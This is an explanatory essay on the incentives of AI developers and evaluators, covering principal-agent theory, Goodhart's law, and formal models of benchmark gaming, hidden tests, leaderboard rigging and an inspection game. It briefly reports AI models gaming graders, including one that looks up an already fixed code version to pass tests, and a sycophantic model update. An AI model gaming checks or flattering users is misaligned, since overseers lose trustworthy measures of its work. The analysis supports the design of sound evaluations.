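# The incentives of developers and evaluators who set AI training and evaluation signals

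## Who sets the signals, and what it means to call them self-interested

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then answers questions, writes, codes and carries out tasks for its users. Its behaviour depends a good deal on choices people make while building it, such as which answers earn a high score in training and which tests the finished model has to pass. A *training signal* is anything that pushes a model's behaviour in a direction during training, such as a reward score, a person's preference between two answers, or a user's thumbs-up. An *evaluation criterion* is a test, metric or threshold that people use to judge the model during or after training. *Developers* are the companies and laboratories that train models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An *evaluator* is anyone who designs or runs a test of a model, whether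 or not they work for the developer.

The people who set AI training and evaluation signals have salaries, employers and reputations, and some own shares. Economists often reason about such people with the *self-interest model*, which assumes that an actor chooses whatever best serves its own payoff (money, market share, status, power), regardless of the reasons it gives. Discussing whether this assumption fits AI developers is hard without first knowing who chooses what, and at which step.

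### How a model gets its behaviour

The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Anthropic describes the collection it used for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as a proprietary mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. This description is in the models' June 2026 system card, a public document on their abilities and risks.

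The result can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers put it through a second stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, describes the steps. Staff first train the model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

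In the simplest version, the total reward for an answer is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is the score from one signal and each w is that signal's weight. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on correctness and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the frank answer gets the higher reward, 0.70 to 0.50. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer gets the higher reward by the same margin. This reversal doesn't require anyone to change their mind about what a good answer is, and an outsider who saw only the list of signals could not tell which weighting was used.

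Automatic graders now do much of the rating. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Barber and Denain describe a typical task as a prompt (repair this bug, build this spreadsheet) and a grader, which may be a software test or another language model with a marking scheme. Training then uses the score to adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights.

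Then the developer decides whether to release. At OpenAI in May 2025, staff ran a candidate model on fixed question sets in mathematics, coding and chat, which the company treated as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced employees talked to it at length and reported how it felt. Finally, a small number of users got the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and the company looked at thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. Somebody also chooses which criteria can block a release. At OpenAI, safety evaluations could, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, while measurements of hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception mostly served to track progress.

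### Who chooses, and what they stand to gain

Owners and top executives decide how much to spend and when to launch, and they gain from revenue, a higher valuation and a lead over rivals. Product managers are responsible for usage, so A/B test results matter more to them than to anyone else at the company. Researchers pick the reward signals and tune the weights. They earn pay and often shares, and they gain standing among other researchers when they have results to show. A safety researcher and a product manager at the same company can want opposite results from the same launch test.

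Paid workers further down the chain compare answers or write tasks. Barber and Denain were told that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 and that a typical contract costs six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. The suppliers include specialist start-ups, older data-labelling firms and the developers' own teams. A supplier gains by selling many tasks quickly, and its contractors gain by finishing them with little effort.

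Benchmark authors build the fixed or renewed sets of tasks that people use to compare models. They have an incentive to get their benchmarks adopted, because a benchmark that no laboratory reports brings them little credit. Some of them work for firms that also sell training material, so one company can sell a developer both the material for training a model and the benchmark for testing it. An employee of one such firm, an environment start-up, told Barber and Denain that requests for training material outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to 1.

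Outside evaluators want fees and access to unreleased models, and only the developer can grant that access. They also want a reputation for catching problems. These goals conflict when an evaluator finds one.

### Hidden knowledge and bad targets

Four ideas from economics help sort out these relationships. A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has different aims and knows more. The difference in knowledge is an *information asymmetry*, in which one party knows something relevant that the other cannot see. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, lists the standard forms, and each has a counterpart in AI development. In hidden action, the principal cannot watch the agent work. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about not knowing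 whether contractors hired to write expert tasks "just" had a language model write them. In hidden information, the principal cannot judge quality before signing, as when a laboratory buys a simulated website and finds it full of bugs. In non-verifiability, the parties can see a fact but cannot prove it to a court or regulator, as with an experienced tester's sense that a model is slightly off.

LaCroix also argues that, among humans, conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for the principal-agent problem. If the principal could see everything, a well-written contract would make even a selfish agent do the job. An agent who fully shares the principal's aims can still do the wrong thing when the two know different things. A bad outcome from delegation is therefore weak evidence of bad intent.

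LaCroix mostly treats the AI system as the agent and people as its principals. The same analysis can treat the developer as the agent, which raises the question of who its principals are. LaCroix distinguishes shareholders, for whom a system works, from stakeholders, whom it affects. A manager who makes a system somewhat less candid to increase usage may serve the shareholders faithfully but the users badly.

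*Public choice* is the branch of economics that models officials and rule-makers as having the same motives as people in markets. The economist Pierre Lemieux wrote for Econlib in 2024 that a person who pursues his own interest in private life goes on doing so as a politician or bureaucrat. In AI, this applies to regulators and to developers who help write their own rules. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient on how commerce shapes safety research, points out that OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation while publicly calling for more government involvement. It warns that heavy participation by established firms in drafting laws leads towards regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees.

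Under *Goodhart's law*, a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. Barber and Denain's interviewees in effect named this as their main worry about quality. For example, a model asked to fix a piece of software and graded by a test suite may look up a later saved version of the code that already contains the fix. Its score goes up, but it learns nothing about fixing software. Suppliers need many rounds of revision to close such loopholes, and the worry remains even though models became less prone to exploiting them over the preceding year. People can also raise a number that decides their bonus or launch date without improving what it is meant to measure.

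### A description and a precaution

"AI developers are self-interested" can be a factual claim about developers, which evidence could refute. It can also be advice to design rules as though every developer were self-interested, because the rules have to work even for the worst developer. Someone can give this advice without believing the factual claim.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume drew this distinction in the 1740s. His essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* endorsed the maxim that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave with no end but private interest. He then found it odd that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". Part of his explanation was that groups behave worse than their members. Honour restrains an individual, but a man who acts with a party can count on its approval for anything that helps the party, and he soon learns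 to ignore outsiders. Hume was writing about parliaments, but the same thing can happen among people working on a product launch.

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, a founder of public choice, worked out the modern defence of assuming self-interest in their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*, in the chapter *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, which is available on Econlib. They give the example of a customer who checks a builder's reputation and thinks fraud unlikely, but still has a lawyer draw up a contract on the assumption that the builder is a rogue. The contract is there to protect the customer if the builder does turn out to be dishonest, so assuming good faith would make it pointless. Assuming the worst in the contract is not a claim about the builder's actual character.

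Their second argument explains why even a realistic average is the wrong guide, and it comes with a calculation. Take a market where each seller is a monopolist who can either supply the competitive quantity or restrict supply to raise the price. With a straight-line demand curve, the loss to society is

W = ½ b (q − q_c)²

where q is the quantity the monopolist supplies, q_c the competitive quantity and b the steepness of the demand curve. Now let half the monopolists maximise profit while the other half, out of public spirit, supply q_c. An observer who fits one average monopolist to this population will place it midway between the two. Half the distance, squared, gives a quarter of the profit-maximiser's loss. But the true average loss is half of it, since half the sellers do the full harm and the rest do none. The accurate-looking average understates the damage by a factor of two. To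 get the right figure from one imaginary monopolist, one has to place it about 71 per cent of the way towards the worst case.

This argument depends on harm growing with the square of the departure from good conduct. When harm grows faster than the departure, bad actors do more damage than good actors make up for, so rules should lean towards suspicion. If harm grew in proportion, rules could be based on average conduct. Steeply rising harm seems a fair assumption for a developer that hides a dangerous ability before release, but it is much less clear for one that inflates a coding score by a point or two.

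Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge that the suspicious assumption has drawbacks. A rule that constrains knaves also constrains everyone else. They give the example of a balanced-budget amendment that might also stop a far-sighted politician from steadying the economy. (Rules built on distrust may also weaken good motives, an effect their method deliberately sets aside.) They also concede that the value of the exercise depends on how people are actually motivated. If people mostly look after one another anyway, strong safeguards add little. The facts about developers' motives therefore still matter to a rule-maker, who has to decide how much effort to put into the contract.

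They also insist on symmetry, meaning that anyone who compares two institutions has to use the same model of human behaviour for both. Otherwise the comparison only shows the difference in assumptions. An argument for government testing of AI models fails this requirement if it assumes that the company is self-interested and the agency is selfless.

### Four accounts of a bad signal

When a developer's reward favours something it should not, or its launch test misses something it should have caught, writers on AI offer four kinds of explanation.

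On the *self-interest* account, somebody chose the signal because it was profitable. The essay in The Gradient comes close to this view. It notes that Anthropic's three training values, helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, are also the main selling point of its model Claude, and finds it a little too coincidental that the leading methods of alignment (making models do what people intend) are so well suited to building better products. The coincidence is real, but customers like helpful and honest assistants, so a developer motivated by ethics and one motivated by profit would choose much of the same list. The essay does not accuse the staff of greed, and it considers most people at OpenAI sincerely interested in the work. It argues that an organisation's objectives differ from those of its members and always include revenue.

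*Honest error* needs no motive. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more frequent in ChatGPT's answers, and later models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures even more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that staff audited, that signal rated answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. The habit then spread to ordinary answers, partly because developers reuse a model's own outputs as training examples. Nobody profited from it, and OpenAI removed the signal once it understood the cause. But a company loses nothing by telling this story, so the case shows that innocent mistakes happen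 without showing how common they are among the mistakes that matter.

On the *sincere mission* account, the people in charge believe in what they are doing and choose signals to match. Anthropic's stated reason for building powerful models while warning about them is that researchers have to study the most capable systems to understand their risks. Sincere people can still choose bad signals, because they can be wrong about what the public needs or want something different from what the public wants. Brennan and Buchanan argue that positions of power go to those who value power most highly and mean to use it for their own projects, "be these moral or otherwise". That description fits a founder with a mission at least as well as one who wants to get rich.

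Finally, there is *market pressure*, under which the developer's wishes hardly matter because a company that chose differently would lose customers or funding to a competitor. This is easy to confuse with self-interest, but a self-interested developer could have picked the better signal at some cost and preferred the money, while a developer under heavy pressure could not have picked it and stayed in business. Brennan and Buchanan show how such pressure can make even fairly decent people act selfishly. In their example, each player values a dollar in someone else's pocket at ten cents, which is enough to make mutual cooperation attractive. Yet a player will cooperate only if it expects 90 per cent of the others to do the same. Below that, everyone acts selfishly in self-defence, including the majority who would rather cooperate.

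### Do the builders' values matter?

The best-known argument that market pressure will shape AI values is Matthew Barnett's 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*. It responds to Pablo Stafforini's worry that the team that first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work) may not represent humanity's goals, either through self-interest or because its members are unusual people. Barnett replies that there will probably be no single "first AGI", because systems will improve step by step. He argues that companies that don't give customers what they want generally lose out to those that do, and that the law constrains them all. Both forces already shape products like GPT-4, and he sees no reason for them to stop. If engineers can make models do as intended, he expects consumer demand and regulation to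 do most to determine AI values, with developers' own values playing a relatively minor part. On this view, people who want to influence AI should worry less about the character of leaders such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and more about markets and institutions.

Barnett concedes that training has large economies of scale, so a few firms may dominate and competition may not dislodge them. He also concedes that a government might take over the field, and that developers may become rich enough to have unusual political power. A commenter on the post took this last point further, arguing that states depend on a monopoly of force, that powerful AI could upset it, and that developers have the expertise and the head start. If so, developers' intentions could matter enormously, just as customers and regulators lose the ability to constrain them. Barnett thinks many in his audience believe that markets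 shape today's limited systems, but that the first team to reach general AI will shape everything afterwards. He rejects the second part of this view, mainly because he expects continuity with the present. That is a reasonable default, but the commenter's worry is that power will not stay where it is now.

The argument has another gap, which matters more for today's signals. Competition punishes sellers only for faults that buyers can notice. In the Adam Smith example that Brennan and Buchanan borrow, the customer does not need a benevolent butcher, but he can at least taste the meat. Chatbot users cannot see the reward weights, and they may enjoy answers that serve them badly. Market forces may therefore leave a developer little freedom over price or coding ability but a great deal over qualities that outsiders cannot check.

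Barnett later went much further. By 2025 he had co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to fully automate the economy. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of technology, so builders can only hasten it or leave it to others. As evidence, it cites cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in the same year, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and two rival filings for the telephone reached the patent office on the same day.

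Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, calls this belief in technological inevitability a faith that leaves its holders blameless. He offers several counterexamples. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. Subsidies kept renewable energy alive until it could compete. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with donors who expected no return. Drago also thinks the thesis is unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always say that a technology nobody built must have lacked a decisive advantage. Neither side is neutral, since Mechanize ends its post by advertising for engineers and Drago runs an AI company. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right, the double invention of the telephone shows that somebody was going to build one, but it is very weak evidence of how much weight a developer must give to a thumbs-up.

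### What would tell the accounts apart

Each account implies a different remedy, and each leads one to expect something different in the record.

| Account | Observation that would favour it | What would change the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Distortions lean towards the developer's profit, grow where outsiders cannot look, and shrink when exposure becomes expensive | Different payoffs: audits, penalties, disclosure |
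| Honest error | Mistakes fall in every direction, including ones that cost the developer, and staff correct them unprompted | Better measurement |
| Sincere mission | The developer keeps to its stated aim at real expense, when nobody is watching; firms with other convictions choose differently in the same market | Different people in charge |
| Market pressure | Firms with unlike owners and beliefs converge on the same signals, move when a rival moves, and lose ground if they hold out | Rules that bind all rivals at once |

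Real evidence will seldom be this clear, because release tests remove some of a model's quirks and leave others. If a model has a hundred accidental quirks, half of which please users and half of which annoy them, A/B tests and user complaints will catch the annoying ones. The remaining quirks all favour profit although nobody intended this, and to an outsider they look exactly like the work of a self-interested designer. The two cases differ in what the staff knew before release and in who decided that user approval should determine which quirks to keep. Good behaviour that goes against a developer's immediate interests is similarly ambiguous, since it can come from conviction or from a calculation that a reputation for conviction will be profitable later.

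The accounts can also all be true, each of different people. A contractor may cut corners for money on a task that an idealistic researcher designed, and a manager may ship the result because a competitor launched last week. The question of whether "the company" was self-interested then has no single answer, but one can still ask which of those people could have stopped the bad signal and what they would have lost by doing so.

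## Formal models of developers who train for the published score

A formal model can start from the self-interest account. The modeller specifies what the developer wants, what it can do and what the evaluator can see, then derives the developer's best choice. The result shows how much harm a purely selfish developer could do under a given test and, with a little extra work, how much of that harm a decent developer would also do. It is not evidence that real developers want what the modeller assumed.

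### One task with a score, one without

Most of these models descend from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which discusses a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing from their teaching in favour of the basic skills on the exam. (In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina had even given her pupils the answers.) The standard economic model couldn't represent this dispute, because its agent had only one task and did more of it for higher pay.

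In the 1991 model, the agent divides effort among several tasks at a private cost. The principal sees noisy measures of some of them and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each measured unit. When the tasks compete for the same hours, raising α on one task means the agent gives up more pay for each hour spent on any other.

Suppose a developer splits its staff's effort between coding ability, c, which a public benchmark scores, and safety, s, which nobody scores. Each unit of coding ability earns α in extra sales. The developer also cares about safety for its own sake, at a rate of 1 per unit. Each kind of work gets harder the more of it the staff do, and more of one makes the other harder too. A simple payoff with these features is

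αc + s − ½c² − ½s² − ½cs

The developer does best with c = (4α − 2)/3 and s = (4 − 2α)/3.

| Reward for coding score (α) | Effort on coding | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 |

The developer cares about safety exactly as much in the last row as in the first. The market has just made coding more attractive.

In the wage setting, the remedy is to lower α, sometimes to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that zero can be best with the example of a home renovation, where the owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the unmeasured qualities are essential and the contractor can shift effort freely, any bonus for punctuality leads contractors to put all their effort into meeting the deadline. The best contract is then a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

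This proof needs an assumption that economists usually leave out. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to some limit, and that within that limit they will do what the principal prefers without extra pay. Otherwise, a contractor on a fixed fee would do no work. Under this assumption, the contractor is already willing to do some of what the principal prefers, and the bonus distracts him from it.

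The remedy is hard to apply to AI. A school board can scrap a bonus, but a benchmark's designer controls only what goes into the score and can't stop customers and investors from rewarding developers for high coding scores.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the multitask model to that choice. Their designer gives each question a weight, v, and the laboratory then decides where to spend. With a single question the best weight is

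v = xw / (x + rs)

where w is the question's value to society, x measures how cheaply the laboratory can improve on it, s is the noise in the result and r is the laboratory's dislike of risk. If w is 1, x is 4 and rs is 1, the weight is 0.8. If x falls to 1, the weight falls to 0.5. Most benchmarks weight every question equally, which would be optimal only by luck.

Haupt and colleagues then estimated how much it costs to improve a model's score, using questions from common benchmarks and a family of small open models. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on example answers, was the cheapest way to raise the score on half of the questions. More pretraining was cheapest for only 14 per cent, and the typical question in that group cost 29 times as much to improve. Weighting all questions equally would therefore encourage a laboratory to work on whatever fine-tuning can fix. Changing the weights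 cannot make up for questions the designer never thought to write. The models tested have only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, so the cost ratios may not apply to larger models.

### Hiding the test

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies such missing questions using a game between one evaluator and one developer. Each task f in the full list of tasks, F, has a social relevance μ(f), which is its share of what people need from a model. Society's payoff is the model's average score across all tasks, weighted by μ. Truong and colleagues assume that the evaluator wants to maximise this payoff and that the developer wants only to maximise its published score.

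The evaluator knows only the tasks in F_E, and the developer knows only those in F_M. The two sets may overlap, and some tasks belong to neither. Companies often build private benchmarks, so the developer may know about tasks the evaluator doesn't, such as an internal safety test.

The evaluator moves first, publishing a scoring rule and a procedure for choosing the test tasks. The developer studies both and picks a model. After any random draw, the evaluator posts the score. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds.

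If the procedure always yields the same published tasks, the developer trains for those and has no reason to work on the rest. Truong and colleagues prove (their Theorem 2.3) that whenever the evaluator's list is incomplete, no fixed public test can guarantee the social optimum. For any such test, their proof constructs a case in which the developer's best response falls short. It adds a single hidden task, assumes that the best model for this task doesn't top the published test, and makes the task worth more than twice all the published tasks together. The theorem doesn't show that every public benchmark fails. If models that are good at the listed tasks are also good at the unlisted ones, a fixed test could do perfectly well.

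Now suppose the evaluator announces that it will draw one task at random from a secret list and score the model on that task alone. Let π̃(f) be the probability the developer assigns to task f being drawn. The developer's best response is to maximise its average score weighted by π̃. A developer that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a safety task will train as though safety made up 30 per cent of the score.

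The developer will do so even if the evaluator has no safety task. The extra incentive comes entirely from what the developer thinks might be on the list, so an evaluator who knows little can benefit from seeming to know more. This also makes the scheme fragile, because a developer that finds out what is on the list, perhaps from a former employee of the evaluator, can go back to ignoring everything else.

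Truong and colleagues bound the loss to society, meaning the gap between the best possible model and the one the developer picks:

loss ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π̃)

B is the largest possible difference between two models on any single task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights, so it ranges from 0 when the weights are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Society loses little if the developer expects the test to resemble what people need.

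Suppose four tasks matter equally, at 25 per cent each. A developer that expects weights of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent is at a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.4B. If it expects 40, 40, 10 and 10, the distance is 0.3 and the bound is 1.2B. The second bound is uninformative because society's payoff is an average of task scores, which cannot differ by more than B if no task score does. The factor of 4 is larger than necessary. Each task's score differs between two models by an amount from −B to B, and working with those differences directly gives a bound of 2B · TV, or 0.6B in the second case.

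### What repeated testing gives away

A single task is a poor basis for ranking models. If scores vary across tasks with variance σ², the average over k tasks has a variance of about σ²/k, so leaderboard operators want a large k. But the developer learns something about the evaluator's habits from each task that becomes known.

In the repeated version of the game, the evaluator draws k tasks every round from the same distribution and the developer learns which they were. Its beliefs start out matching μ and drift towards what the evaluator tends to ask. After t rounds it has seen m = kt tasks, and

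loss ≤ 4B · m / (m + |F|)

where |F| is the number of tasks in the full list. With 1,000 tasks and 50 revealed per round, the bound is 0.19B after the first round, 0.52B after the third and 0.92B after the sixth. After the seventh, with 350 tasks revealed, it is 1.04B, which is more than society can possibly lose. It keeps rising towards 4B.

The formula gives an upper bound on the loss, and the bound is uninformative once it exceeds B. That happens in round seven, but it does not mean a private test stops working then. With 2B in place of 4B, the bound stays informative until round 20. The timing also depends on how firmly the developer holds its first beliefs, which the proof gives the weight of |F| earlier observations, or 1,000 in this example. If they had the weight of only one observation, the bound would be 3.9B after a single round. Truong and colleagues concede that developers' beliefs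 are not always measurable, so nobody can say which number fits a real company.

How long an evaluator's guarantee lasts depends on the share of its tasks it has revealed. A weekly leaderboard that reveals 50 tasks at a time uses up its guarantee in under two months, while a yearly exam that reveals 10 would take 34 years. An evaluator can also keep the tasks secret after use and publish only how it chose and graded them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends this because publishing items speeds up training for the test, while publishing procedures lets outsiders hold the evaluator to account. Even if the tasks stay secret, a developer's own exercises may closely resemble a test it has never seen, since, as *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out, any task precise enough for a benchmark is precise enough to train on. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*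 (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated an evaluation market and found that private tests narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

The other defence is to keep changing the questions. Truong and colleagues let the evaluator find gaps in its coverage, for instance through user complaints, and shift a fraction ρ of the test towards them each round. If ρ is 0.1, about 12 per cent of the original bias remains after 20 rounds, plus some error from the random way in which gaps come to light. Adding the cost of noise to the cost of leakage, they derive the best number of tasks per round:

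k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

With 1,000 tasks, ρ at 0.1 and σ at 0.5 (the most it can be for scores between 0 and 1), k* is about 5. The average score on five tasks has a standard error of roughly 22 percentage points, too large for a leaderboard to separate close competitors. The formula gives noise and leakage equal weight, which a company that runs a leaderboard probably wouldn't do.

To test the theory, Truong and colleagues took the answers of 48 language models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and fitted a statistical model that explained the results with eight underlying skills. From this they built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that relied on four of the eight skills, and the simulated developer had a fixed budget of ability to spread over all eight. With a fixed public test, the developer fell well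 short of the social optimum however many tasks the test contained. Under the random draw, a developer that knew of all eight skills and could sample enough tasks came close to the optimum.

A simulation then ran the repeated game for 200 rounds. Without correction, the loss grew steadily, and it grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. With correction, it rose, peaked and fell. It also stayed at some hundredths of a point per round or less, although the theorem allows 3.8B by the last round when each round reveals 32 tasks. The simulation therefore matches the shape the theory predicts and suggests that the theoretical ceiling is very loose. It doesn't test how companies behave, because the developers were a few lines of code that followed the theory, though the questions and answers were real. The fixed budget, under which a gain in one skill means a loss in another, was also an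 assumption. If skills tend to improve together in practice, narrow training benefits developers less and does less harm to society.

### Evaluators with aims of their own

The evaluator in this game is selfless but the developer is not, which violates Brennan and Buchanan's rule of symmetry. An earlier paper, also called *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023), drops the assumption that the evaluator is selfless. It describes three players: a subject who takes a test, an evaluator who designs it for its own ends, and a society that relies on the result.

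One model represents every possible condition of the subject as a state. It classifies states by whether society values them, whether the evaluator wants them, whether they pass the test, and whether the subject can reach them with the effort available, which gives 2⁴ = 16 kinds. Most earlier work on gaming dealt with states that the subject can reach and that pass the test, but that the evaluator doesn't want. Including society as a third player adds states that suit both the subject and the evaluator but leave society worse off. In grade inflation, for example, students enjoy higher marks and the university gets better teaching reviews and larger donations, so neither has a reason to complain.

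Adding the third player also changes who deserves blame. In one of Laufer and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a capable law graduate from a modest background takes golf lessons because elite firms look for people who fit in. In a two-player model, she is gaming the firm's interview. But the firm is using golf as a stand-in for class, and her lessons help a competent lawyer get a job she deserves. An AI counterpart might be a test that penalises a model for admitting ignorance. *Open-World Evaluations* mentions medical multiple-choice questions on which always guessing raises the score, though it harms clinical decisions. A developer that trains its model to guess breaks no rule, and the scoring is mainly at fault.

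Laufer and colleagues classify 16 situations, but their framework has no payoffs or equilibrium, so it doesn't predict how often each occurs. Still, it shows that the random draw works only if the evaluator publishes noisy scores, withholds its tasks and spends money every round on finding its own blind spots. A benchmark company that depends on being quoted would rather have stable rankings and a large published test that everybody can run, and it may have customers among the developers it ranks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models firms that spend money to influence what benchmarks reward, and concludes that private producers will invest less in valid tests than society needs.

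### How many datasets it takes to win

Real leaderboards have many entrants, and rivalry changes what each one trains for. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, set up a contest in which each developer has a model of unknown quality and can inflate its score with work specific to the benchmark, so a high rank may reflect drilling as well as quality. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, let developers choose which skills to invest in, each trying to win head-to-head comparisons at the lowest cost. In one of their examples two developers compete on two equally weighted skills, and each is four times as productive as its rival in one of them. Each then puts everything into its strong skill and nothing into the other. A developer can therefore neglect a skill that counts fully towards the score, which means that neglect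 alone doesn't show that a measurement was missing. (In public leaderboard data they found that developers improve most where they trail, though they don't claim that the leaderboard is the cause.)

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) use election theory in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* to study how much cheating a developer would need to come first. They treat each dataset in a benchmark as a voter that ranks the models, which are the candidates. A developer that trains on a dataset's questions is in effect bribing that voter to move its model up. Finding the least cheating needed to win is NP-hard under some common rules for combining the rankings, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty doesn't prevent rigging in practice, because benchmarks are small, and Gordienko and colleagues found exact answers with standard software.

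Benchmarks usually rank models by their average score across datasets. Under this rule, a developer's best strategy is to train on the datasets where its model has the most room for improvement until it closes the gap with the leader. Suppose a model scores 0.3, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75 on five datasets, an average of 0.60, and the leader averages 0.70. Training on the first dataset until the model gets everything right raises its average to 0.74, which is enough to pass the leader. Mean win rate counts only the share of competitors a model matches or beats on each dataset, so a large gain on one dataset earns no more than first place on that dataset.

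Gordienko and colleagues ran the calculation for every model on two public benchmarks, covering 22 models on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, and 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the number of datasets that the median model would need to train on to come first.

| Rule for combining results | MMLU (57 datasets) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
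| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These figures assume that a model gets a perfect score on any dataset it trains on and gets no worse at anything else. Both assumptions make cheating easier, so a real developer would probably need to train on more datasets. But models near the top are more of a concern than the median model, because companies that care about first place usually start close to it. On MMLU, 14 per cent of the models could have reached first place under the average rule by training on five subjects or fewer. Win rates also have a drawback, because a model's result depends on which competitors are on the list. HELM, the evaluation project whose MMLU results Gordienko and colleagues used, switched from win rates to average scores for a 2025 leaderboard partly for that reason.

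### If the developer means well

These results depend to very different degrees on developers being selfish. The rigging counts don't depend on it at all, because they measure the opportunity to rig. A developer gets the same undeserved lift in its score whether it copied a benchmark's questions on purpose or bought training exercises that later turned out to match them closely.

The multitask model already assumes the developer has some goodwill. In the worked example, the developer cared about safety at a rate of 1 and gave it up once the reward for coding reached 2. If its concern were 2, it would split its effort equally even at that reward. The outcome depends on the strength of the concern relative to the market's reward, and competition can keep raising the reward while the concern stays the same. Goodwill also matters for the remedy, because weakening the reward for scores helps only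 if the developer wants to do the neglected work, whereas a random private test is meant to work even on a developer that doesn't care.

Theorem 2.3 depends more on the assumption that developers are self-interested. A developer that trains for what it believes people need will cover tasks that it knows about and the evaluator doesn't, with or without a test, though it still cannot train for a task that nobody has thought of. Its beliefs may also be wrong, and the same bound, 4B · TV(μ, π̃), applies. The proof requires only that the developer maximise an average under some set of weights, whether those weights come from guesses about the test or sincere convictions about the public good. A sincere developer with a distorted picture of what people need can therefore do as much damage as a cynical one with the same distortion.

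Most developers presumably have mixed aims. If a developer gives weight λ to its expected score and 1 − λ to society's true payoff, the distance TV shrinks in proportion to λ and the bound becomes 4Bλ · TV(μ, π̃). A lower λ therefore gives a lower bound, but a company competing for customers may not be free to choose a low λ.

Leakage would hurt a sincere developer less, but might still hurt it somewhat. If the developer respects the evaluator, it may treat the tasks it sees as evidence of what matters, and so overlook the same things the evaluator does.

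A developer's neglect of an unscored skill is weak evidence about its motives. Its response to a change in the test would be better evidence. When an evaluator replaces a public test with a private random one, a developer that trains for the score should broaden its training, while one that already trained for users' needs has little reason to change. Outsiders seldom see training budgets, but they can check whether skills missing from the old test start to improve faster than the skills it covered.

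## Models of inspection and competition

A developer can train for the score, but it can also publish a wrong result because staff picked the most favorable settings or left out failures. Checking a result costs money, since the evaluator needs access to the model, a copy of the test setup and a lot of computing, and the result may turn out to be honest. So the evaluator has to decide how often to check and the developer how often to inflate its results, and the best choice for each depends on what the other does.

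### The inspection game

In what economists call an inspection game, a developer can publish an honest result or an inflated one, and an inspector can look or not. Inflating gains the developer g if the inspector doesn't look. If the inspector does look, the developer gets no gain and loses F, which could be a fine or a scandal. Looking lowers the inspector's payoff by c, and catching an inflated result raises it by b. With g = 10, F = 10, c = 2 and b = 10, an inflated result gives the developer 10 and the inspector 0 if the inspector doesn't look, and gives them −10 and 8 if the inspector does. An honest result gives the developer 0 either way, and gives the inspector 0 without looking and −2 with looking.

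| | Inspector looks | Inspector doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Developer inflates | −10, 8 | 10, 0 |
| Developer is honest | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

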